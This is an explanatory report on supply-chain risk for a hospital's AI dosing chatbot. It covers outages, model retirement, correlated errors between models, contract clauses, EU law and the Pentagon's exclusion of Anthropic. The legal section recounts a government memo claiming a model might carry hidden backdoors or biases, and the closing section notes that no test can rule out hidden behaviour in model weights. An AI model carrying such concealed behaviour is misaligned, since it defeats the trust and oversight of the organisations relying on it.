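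In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described three more faults, this time in its programming tool and related products. One came from a new line in the system prompt that limited the length of answers. Several weeks of tests had found no problem with the line, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed it four days after release. According to the company, customers who used the models through its API weren't affected.

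The hospital's integrator writes its own system prompt, so it could cause the same kind of damage by asking the chatbot to be brief. The integrator should therefore repeat the clinical questions after it edits the prompt, as well as after the provider's updates.

### Outages and their shared causes

Complete outages are at least easy to notice, and they are common enough for the hospital to plan for them. The AI Downside's *Claude Keeps Going Down, and Anthropic's Own Status Page Says So* (2026) counted about 20 incidents in the first 24 days of August 2026, ranging from slow service to full disruptions.

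Four larger outages had different causes. The details come from Amazon's and Cloudflare's reports, Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) and The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026).

| Date | Cause | Duration | AI services affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2025 | A fault in the system that manages internet addresses for an Amazon database service | About 15 hours | Perplexity, an AI search service, along with many other companies |
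| 18 November 2025 | An oversized file in the bot filter of Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites | About 3 hours for most traffic, almost 6 in all | ChatGPT and Claude |
| 14 December 2025 | A network routing mistake at Anthropic | 78 minutes | Several Claude models |
| 3 September 2026 | No clear cause given by the next day | Overlapping failures within about three hours | ChatGPT, Claude and Grok |

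Only the Amazon outage clearly lasted longer than the half-day limit set by the hospital's board. The hospital couldn't judge the risk of such a long outage from a provider's average uptime, since one 15-hour failure and 90 ten-minute failures add up to the same downtime.

The Cloudflare outage showed that competing AI services can fail from a common cause. OpenAI and Anthropic have different models, but a doctor who switched from ChatGPT's website to Claude's that morning could have found both down. The hospital is unlikely to list Cloudflare as a supplier unless the integrator tells it which companies carry the chatbot's traffic.

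The September 2026 failures are harder to interpret. The AI Downside blames the few cloud and traffic companies that AI services share, but acknowledges that users leaving the first service to fail might have overloaded the others. If so, two services with no supplier in common could still fail together because each is the other's backup. One Claude model kept working while another returned errors, so a standby model from the same company would have been useful that day.

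Each additional supplier the chatbot needs at the same time makes it less reliable. Suppose the model provider, the cloud and the traffic company each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. At least one of them is then down 0.3% of the time, so the chatbot is down for about 26 hours a year, compared with about nine if it needed only one such supplier.

### Time to recover and time to survive

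A customer can usually wait out an outage, but not the retirement of a model. David Simchi-Levi, an operations researcher at MIT, developed a way to prepare for the loss of a supplier without estimating how likely it is. The customer compares the time to recover (how long it takes to restore full service) with the time to survive (how long it can meet its needs until then). If the time to recover is longer, the customer needs to shorten it or extend the time to survive.

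*From Superstorms to Factory Fires* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and Wei, 2014) describes the use of this approach at Ford, where the suppliers whose loss would have hurt most were ones from which the company bought relatively little. A hospital that examined only its largest contracts could similarly overlook the firm that fine-tuned its medical model.

Suppose the AI company retires the base model, so the medical fine-tune stops working. The hospital might estimate its time to recover as follows:

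| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Choose a new base model and agree terms | 2 weeks |
| Make a new medical fine-tune | 4 weeks |
| Test its advice and correct the faults | 6 weeks |
| Adapt the prompts and train the doctors | 2 weeks |
| Total | 14 weeks, or 98 days |

The chatbot can fall back on its general model, so the half-day limit for a complete outage doesn't apply. But pharmacists have to check more of the general model's answers, and the hospital estimates that they would fall too far behind after 14 days. If the AI company gives 60 days' notice, the minimum that Anthropic promised in 2025, work on the replacement continues for 38 days after the old model disappears, which is 24 days longer than the hospital can manage.

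An extra 24 days' notice would close the gap. The hospital could also keep a fine-tune of a second base model ready, as in the earlier estimate of the cost of retiring a model. Only the last two weeks of work would then remain, well within the notice period. But the model could disappear without notice, for instance if a government barred its supplier, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Those two weeks would then use up all the time the hospital had.

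Testing takes longest because it takes many answers to show that serious mistakes are rare. To be 95% confident that the new model gives a wrong dose less than 1% of the time, the pharmacist needs about 300 answers with no mistakes, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. With one mistake, the number rises to about 475. At ten minutes per answer, checking 300 would take 50 hours, and the pharmacist may have to start again if the integrator changes the prompt to correct a fault. A record of the old model's answers would speed this up by letting the pharmacist concentrate on the differences.

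The method is reliable only if both estimates are accurate. Suppliers tend to be optimistic about how quickly they can recover, so the hospital should ask for evidence from an earlier replacement. It can measure its time to survive by switching off the medical model for a day and seeing how much work piles up. It should repeat the exercise every year as doctors' reliance on the chatbot grows.

### Concentration from chips to applications

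How easily the hospital can replace a supplier also depends on how many other suppliers there are. *The AI Supply Chain* (Gambacorta and Shreeti, 2025), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, examines competition in chips, cloud services, data, models and applications. According to Sheh and Geappen's summary of the paper, there are few real alternatives to Nvidia's chips because so much AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming them. Nvidia relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture the chips, which exposes Nvidia's customers to political tension over Taiwan.

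The markets for cloud infrastructure and language models are also concentrated, so a customer who wants a large supplier has only a few to choose from. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon had 29% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, according to Synergy Research Group. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, though other ways of counting could change the order.

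The time that the hospital has to react varies greatly from one layer to another.

| Layer | What a failure would do | How soon the hospital would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Raise prices and limit capacity, while existing machines keep running | Months |
| Cloud | Stop the chatbot | Minutes |
| Data | Make the next version of the model less accurate or up to date | Months or years |
| Models | Change the answers, or force the hospital to find a replacement | From minutes to months |
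| Applications | Leave nobody to maintain the chatbot if the integrator closes | Days or weeks |

The hospital can't do anything about the world's dependence on TSMC, so it may have to accept that risk. It can do more about cloud failures, which are also more sudden.

A large cloud company may serve a single hospital more reliably than a small one would, but its failures may harm society more because they stop thousands of organisations at once. This is one reason financial regulators in Britain and the European Union now supervise some technology companies that many banks rely on.

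Using several kinds of chip makes Anthropic less dependent on Nvidia, but its engineers have to keep three different systems giving equivalent answers, which made the 2025 bugs harder to diagnose. This mix of chips offers little protection against a disruption in Taiwan, because TSMC makes chips for all three companies involved.

### Different models with the same mistakes

A second model can keep the chatbot running during an outage. The hospital could also use it to check the first model's answers, but this check is less reliable than one would expect because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about 33% if they had chosen at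 random among three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Suppose two models each give a wrong dose 4% of the time, and the integrator sends every disagreement to the pharmacist. If the models erred independently and chose at random among three wrong doses, the comparison would catch almost 99% of the first model's errors. But if the second model is wrong in half the cases where the first is wrong, and 60% of those shared errors are identical, the two agree on a wrong dose in 30% of the first model's errors, and the comparison catches only 70%.

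That may still be worth having, but it can't replace the pharmacist. The 60% figure comes from general test questions, and the rate for doses could be higher or lower. The integrator can measure it by giving both models the hospital's clinical questions and counting the identical mistakes. The rate will be higher if both models' retrieval databases contain the same outdated guideline.

### The cost of a second supplier

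The hospital has several ways to arrange a standby. The costs are invented, like its other figures.

| Standby | Yearly cost | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| A fine-tune of another company's hosted model | $40,000 | Covers outages if the two don't share a cloud or traffic company, and retirement of the main model. Either provider can still change its model |
| The same open-weight model at a second host | $15,000 | Covers outages at the first host. The customer can move the weights, but both copies make the same mistakes |
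| A small open-weight model on the hospital's own server | $60,000 | Covers internet failures, unannounced changes and withdrawal. The hospital needs staff to maintain it, and its answers may be worse |

The cheapest option is available only if the medical software firm fine-tuned an open-weight model and the licence lets other companies host the result. The hospital wouldn't have to find a new model, but it shouldn't assume that both hosts would serve the model identically, because 11 of the 31 endpoints tested by Gao and colleagues differed from the published weights. Running a model equality test before signing and every few months afterwards would cost very little compared with the rest of the arrangement.

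Running a model on the hospital's own server costs $20,000 a year more than the hosted fine-tune. If losing both hosted models for more than half a day would cost the hospital $50,000, the server would have to prevent such a loss at least once every two and a half years to justify the extra expense through avoided outages alone. That seems unlikely if the hosted models use separate clouds and traffic companies. The server makes more sense if the hospital also wants to keep patient data on-site, or if it fears losing access to foreign or restricted models without warning.

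Hosting a model also gives the hospital more work. An outside provider cannot change or retire the copy on the hospital's server, but the hospital must pay someone to be on call if it wants the server repaired at night. A large hospital group could spread that cost over many sites. A small clinic would probably do better with paper guidelines and the pharmacist's telephone number, which depend on neither the cloud nor a model.

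Whichever standby the hospital chooses, doctors should use it for a few hours every month. An untested standby may have an expired access key, an old prompt or a guideline that the main system no longer uses. Regular use also shows whether the standby can handle a full day's questions. The pharmacist can add any mistakes that both models make to the list of clinical questions.

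## Contracts, legal duties and the exclusion of suppliers

A standby works best if the hospital knows about a change in advance, and a contract can require a supplier to give that warning. European law also requires some suppliers to pass information to their customers. US law lets the government exclude a supplier from federal work. In 2026 the government excluded Anthropic after the company refused to drop two limits on military use of its models.

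### What providers grant and what buyers can ask for

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's April 2026 guide contains sample contract wording for AI products. The table compares that wording with the standard business terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud, broadly as they stood in 2025. Providers revise their terms often, so the hospital should read the current versions.

| Subject | What the guide proposes | What the standard terms granted |
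|---|---|---|
| Changes to the model | 30 days' notice, with a right to delay or refuse | Notice before a model retires, but no right to refuse an update |
| Training on customer data | Only with written consent | No training on business customers' data by default |
| Incidents | Notice within 2 hours if critical, otherwise 24 | Prompt notice of breaches of customer data, but not of faulty answers |
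| Audits | Inspection on 30 days' notice | Mainly reports from independent auditors |
| Subcontractors | The same duties as the supplier, and a right to reject them | A list of those that handle personal data, and a chance to object |
| End of service | 12 to 18 months' notice and help with the move | Much less for a single model: at least 60 days from Anthropic, for example |
| Liability | A cap with exceptions, such as privacy violations | A cap, usually at about a year's fees |

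The standard terms come closest to the guide on training, where suppliers promise not to train their models on data from business accounts. That promise doesn't cover personal accounts, so a doctor who pastes a patient's record into one may be giving it to a company that trains on such data.

On most other subjects, the hospital has to negotiate with the integrator, because a provider with millions of customers won't let one hospital veto an update. The integrator can agree to test each new version first and to stay on a dated snapshot for as long as the provider offers it. It can't honestly promise 30 days' notice of every change if the provider doesn't promise it any notice. If the integrator signs anyway, the hospital may have a claim for damages later, but it still won't get the notice.

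In the United States, a software vendor that needs access to protected health information becomes a "business associate" under the privacy law HIPAA, according to TechInformed, which cites the US health department. The vendor must then sign an additional agreement on how it will handle the data. The Health Sector Coordinating Council wants the vendor to get similar agreements from its cloud and AI providers before they receive any patient data.

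The guide's sample wording also requires a vendor to destroy patient data embedded in a model's weights when the contract ends. This is much harder than deleting a file, since the vendor may have to retrain or discard the model. The ban on training is therefore the more useful protection.

### Five clauses for the hospital

The hospital's lawyers would have to turn these clauses into formal language. The notice periods come from the guide.

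1. Changes. The integrator will tell the hospital 30 days before it changes a model, the system prompt, a filter or the search software, and 72 hours before a security fix. The hospital may test the change and refuse it. If a change makes the answers worse, the integrator will restore the previous version. If a provider gives the integrator less warning, the integrator will pass it on the same day. The chatbot will display a clear notice whenever it runs without the medical model.

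2. Incidents. The integrator will report anything that could endanger patients within two hours of learning about it, even if it happened at another hospital. It will report other incidents within 24 hours. It will hand over the relevant logs, help to investigate and explain the cause in writing.

3. Data. Nobody will use the hospital's records, questions or answers to train, test or improve a model without the hospital's written consent. When the contract ends, the integrator will return the data within 30 days in a format that other systems can read, then delete its own copies.

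4. Suppliers and inspections. The integrator will list every company, model and outside service behind the chatbot, and will tell the hospital before it adds or replaces one. It will hold those companies to the same rules on data and incidents. The hospital may inspect the integrator's records on 30 days' notice.

5. Continuity and exit. The integrator will give 12 months' notice before it stops supplying the chatbot and will help the hospital move to a replacement. It will tell the hospital at once if a supplier plans to retire a model or a government restricts one. If the integrator can't provide a tested substitute, the hospital may leave without penalty.

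The hospital can check some of these promises better than others. An inexpensive daily test may reveal an unannounced change to a model. But no test available to the hospital would reliably show that an AI company had trained on the hospital's records, so it has to rely on audits and on the supplier's fear of being caught.

The 12 months' notice applies to the chatbot, but the AI company may give much less notice for the model inside it. The integrator has to cover the difference and will probably charge for it.

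Compensation is a poor substitute for any of this. Suppose the chatbot costs $10,000 a month. The guide's sample wording guarantees 99.9% uptime, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, and gives a 5% credit for each further 0.1% of downtime. If the credit applies to the monthly fee, a 15-hour outage would return about $9,500. If a wrong dose cost the hospital $2 million, a liability cap of one year's fees would limit the supplier's share to $120,000 and leave the hospital to pay the rest.

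The guide warns against setting too low a cap on damages for patient harm, but its sample wording doesn't list patient harm among the exceptions to the cap. The wording lifts the cap for gross negligence but not for ordinary carelessness. The hospital should ask for a separate, higher limit for injuries to patients.

### European duties and their dates

Three European laws give suppliers duties that don't depend on a customer's bargaining power. Several of the dates when these duties take effect have changed since the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024.

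| Law | Main duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Makers of general-purpose models document them for companies that build on them | Since 2 August 2025; models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 25 | Suppliers to a high-risk AI system give its provider the information and access it needs | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
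| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers keep track of components and report flaws that attackers are exploiting | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| DORA | Financial firms put set terms in their technology contracts, and supervisors oversee critical providers | Since 17 January 2025; first critical providers named in November 2025 |

Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, the maker of the base model must tell the integrator what the model can and can't do, and must publish a summary of its training content. The fuller documentation goes to companies that build AI systems, so a European hospital that only uses a chatbot built on the model would still need a contract to get a copy. Makers of free, open-source models don't have to supply the documentation unless the model is powerful enough for the law to class it as a systemic risk.

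Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an integrator that turns another company's general chatbot into a high-risk system becomes the provider and takes on the legal duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, specifies that the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing.

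The original provider is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. An integrator should therefore read the provider's terms before it starts building, because such a clause could leave the integrator with all the duties and little of the information needed to meet them.

A separate rule requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and each company that supplies a model, tool or component for it. The rule exempts volunteers who publish free tools, but not makers of free general-purpose models. In April, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that parliamentary officials wanted to extend the duty to cooperate to makers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches. The final text makes breaches of both rules punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide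 turnover.

A chatbot that recommends doses would probably count as a medical device in Europe, so the later date, August 2028, would apply. The duties may also be lighter than Article 25 suggests, because the European Commission has until August 2027 to decide where medical device law already gives equal protection, and it can limit the AI Act's requirements there. A system on the market before the deadline is exempt until its design changes significantly. Replacing the base model might be such a change, in which case the integrator would take on the new duties while handling the replacement.

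The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware sold in the EU. Manufacturers must check the third-party components they use and keep a bill of materials that lists at least the top-level dependencies, which is less than CISA now asks for. They don't have to give the list to customers. If attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product, its manufacturer must warn the authorities within 24 hours and must also inform affected users. Medical devices fall outside the law because they have their own rules. For other high-risk AI systems, meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements also satisfies the AI Act's.

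DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, applies to banks, insurers and other financial firms. They must keep a register of their technology contracts, and those contracts must include terms on subcontracting, audits and exit. In November 2025, European supervisors designated 19 technology providers as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Supervisors can inspect these companies and impose daily penalties on those that don't cooperate.

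The first list of suppliers designated under DORA didn't include OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank therefore has a supervised supplier if it uses a model through one of the designated cloud companies, but may not if it buys the same model directly from its maker. DORA gives the hospital no rights, but the hospital can ask a cloud company for the audit and exit terms the company already offers banks.

### How US agencies can exclude a supplier

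Two US laws allow an agency to exclude a supplier as a supply chain risk. Congress gave the Pentagon this power in 2010, in what is now section 3252 of Title 10. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gave a similar power to the heads of other agencies and set up a council that can recommend orders covering many agencies at once.

| | 2018 Act (41 U.S.C. 4713) | Pentagon authority (10 U.S.C. 3252) |
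|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "Any person" | "An adversary" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it |
| Advice the agency needs first | A joint recommendation from its purchasing and information chiefs, based on a risk assessment | Consultation with purchasing officials, including a risk assessment by the intelligence under secretary |
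| Supplier's chance to respond | 30 days, though the agency can act first if national security is urgent | None required in advance |
| Written finding | The exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to Congress | Required | Required |
| Where the supplier can sue | Only in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit | An ordinary federal court |

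An exclusion under section 3252 covers national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding forces. The section doesn't let the Pentagon bar a company from selling to other agencies, or forbid defence contractors to deal with that company on unrelated work.

### The dispute over Claude

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, before the dispute. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

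Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the department told Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

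On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He warned that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. On 3 March, Hegseth issued formal designations under both laws.

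The government's case rested on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also saw growing hostility in the company's statements to the press and its questions about how the military had used Claude. In a later declaration, Michael described a meeting at which Anthropic had suggested the department could call it in real time to ask for an exception. A commander who had to wait for a supplier's answer during an operation would have a serious problem.

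Anthropic replied that it had no such control. Once it has delivered a model to the military's systems, it can't change the model, shut it down or see what users ask it. To update a model, Anthropic has to deliver a whole new one, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. The government didn't rebut this evidence, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

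### Two courts, two answers

In August 2026, the California court ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the definition in section 3252, and that the designation was arbitrary. Nothing in the record showed which less intrusive measures the department had considered. Lin found Michael's memo hard to reconcile with his email to Anthropic's chief executive on 4 March, the day after the designation, which said "we are very close here" about a new contract.

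The case under the 2018 Act went to the D.C. Circuit, which in April declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk, the court weighed one company's financial loss against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in the supplier might be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

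On 25 September the same two judges upheld the designation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology industry group that opposes the ruling, explains that the majority read "manipulate" as skilfully controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow it. Neither word requires a bad motive, so the majority looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". According to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, held that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the Secretary's job.

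Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding from the wording and history of the 2018 Act that Congress had meant it for hostile actors who use deception. She argued that the majority's reading treats a contractor as certain to engage in manipulation once it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department considers unreasonable. Her objection applies well beyond Anthropic, because many software companies restrict how customers may use their products.

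The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the definition of a supply chain risk than on the Constitution. They involve different laws, one of which refers to an adversary and the other to any person, but the California court found constitutional violations and the D.C. Circuit found none.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary almost unlimited power over contractors and that he skipped the notice the law requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would agree. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the government.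 Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and the court could rehear the case and still rule against Anthropic.

### Whether a supplier's control over its model is a supply chain risk

The courts had to interpret two statutes, but a risk manager can ask more simply whether a buyer should worry about a supplier's power to change or restrict its own model.

One view is that supply chain risk should include threats that don't involve a hostile supplier. Boyens and colleagues count floods, shoddy work and new sanctions as supply chain threats. The hospital has planned for its base model's retirement without suspecting the AI company of malice. A supplier's motive may affect how likely it is to withdraw a product, but the buyer loses the product whatever the motive. The military also has a particular reason to care about trust, because no available test can rule out hidden behaviour in a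 model's weights.

The other answer is that a published restriction is part of the product. A lorry with a five-tonne limit isn't a supply chain risk to a haulier who read the specification, and a haulier with heavier loads can buy a different lorry. The Pentagon knew about Anthropic's two limits before it signed, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them on the military's copies. Every AI company also decides what its next model will do, so if that power alone makes a supplier a risk, the label fits all of them and doesn't help a buyer choose between them.

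Both answers are partly right, because they describe different powers. A company that runs a model for its customers can change it overnight, which is a supply chain risk in the ordinary sense. The risk is much smaller when the buyer holds a fixed copy, as the Pentagon did, although the buyer still depends on the supplier for newer versions. A restriction in the contract is mainly something to negotiate, unless the supplier can tighten it later.

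Calling something a risk also doesn't settle how to respond to it. Risk managers usually look for the cheapest adequate remedy, such as a copy of the model that doesn't change, a longer notice period or a second supplier. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude and choose another company. Forbidding its contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated work would have done little to protect a military system that no longer used Claude.

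The hospital could face a smaller version of the same dispute if the AI company changed its usage policy to prohibit advice on doses. Before signing, the hospital should ask whether the current policy allows such advice, and have the integrator agree to give notice if the policy becomes stricter.
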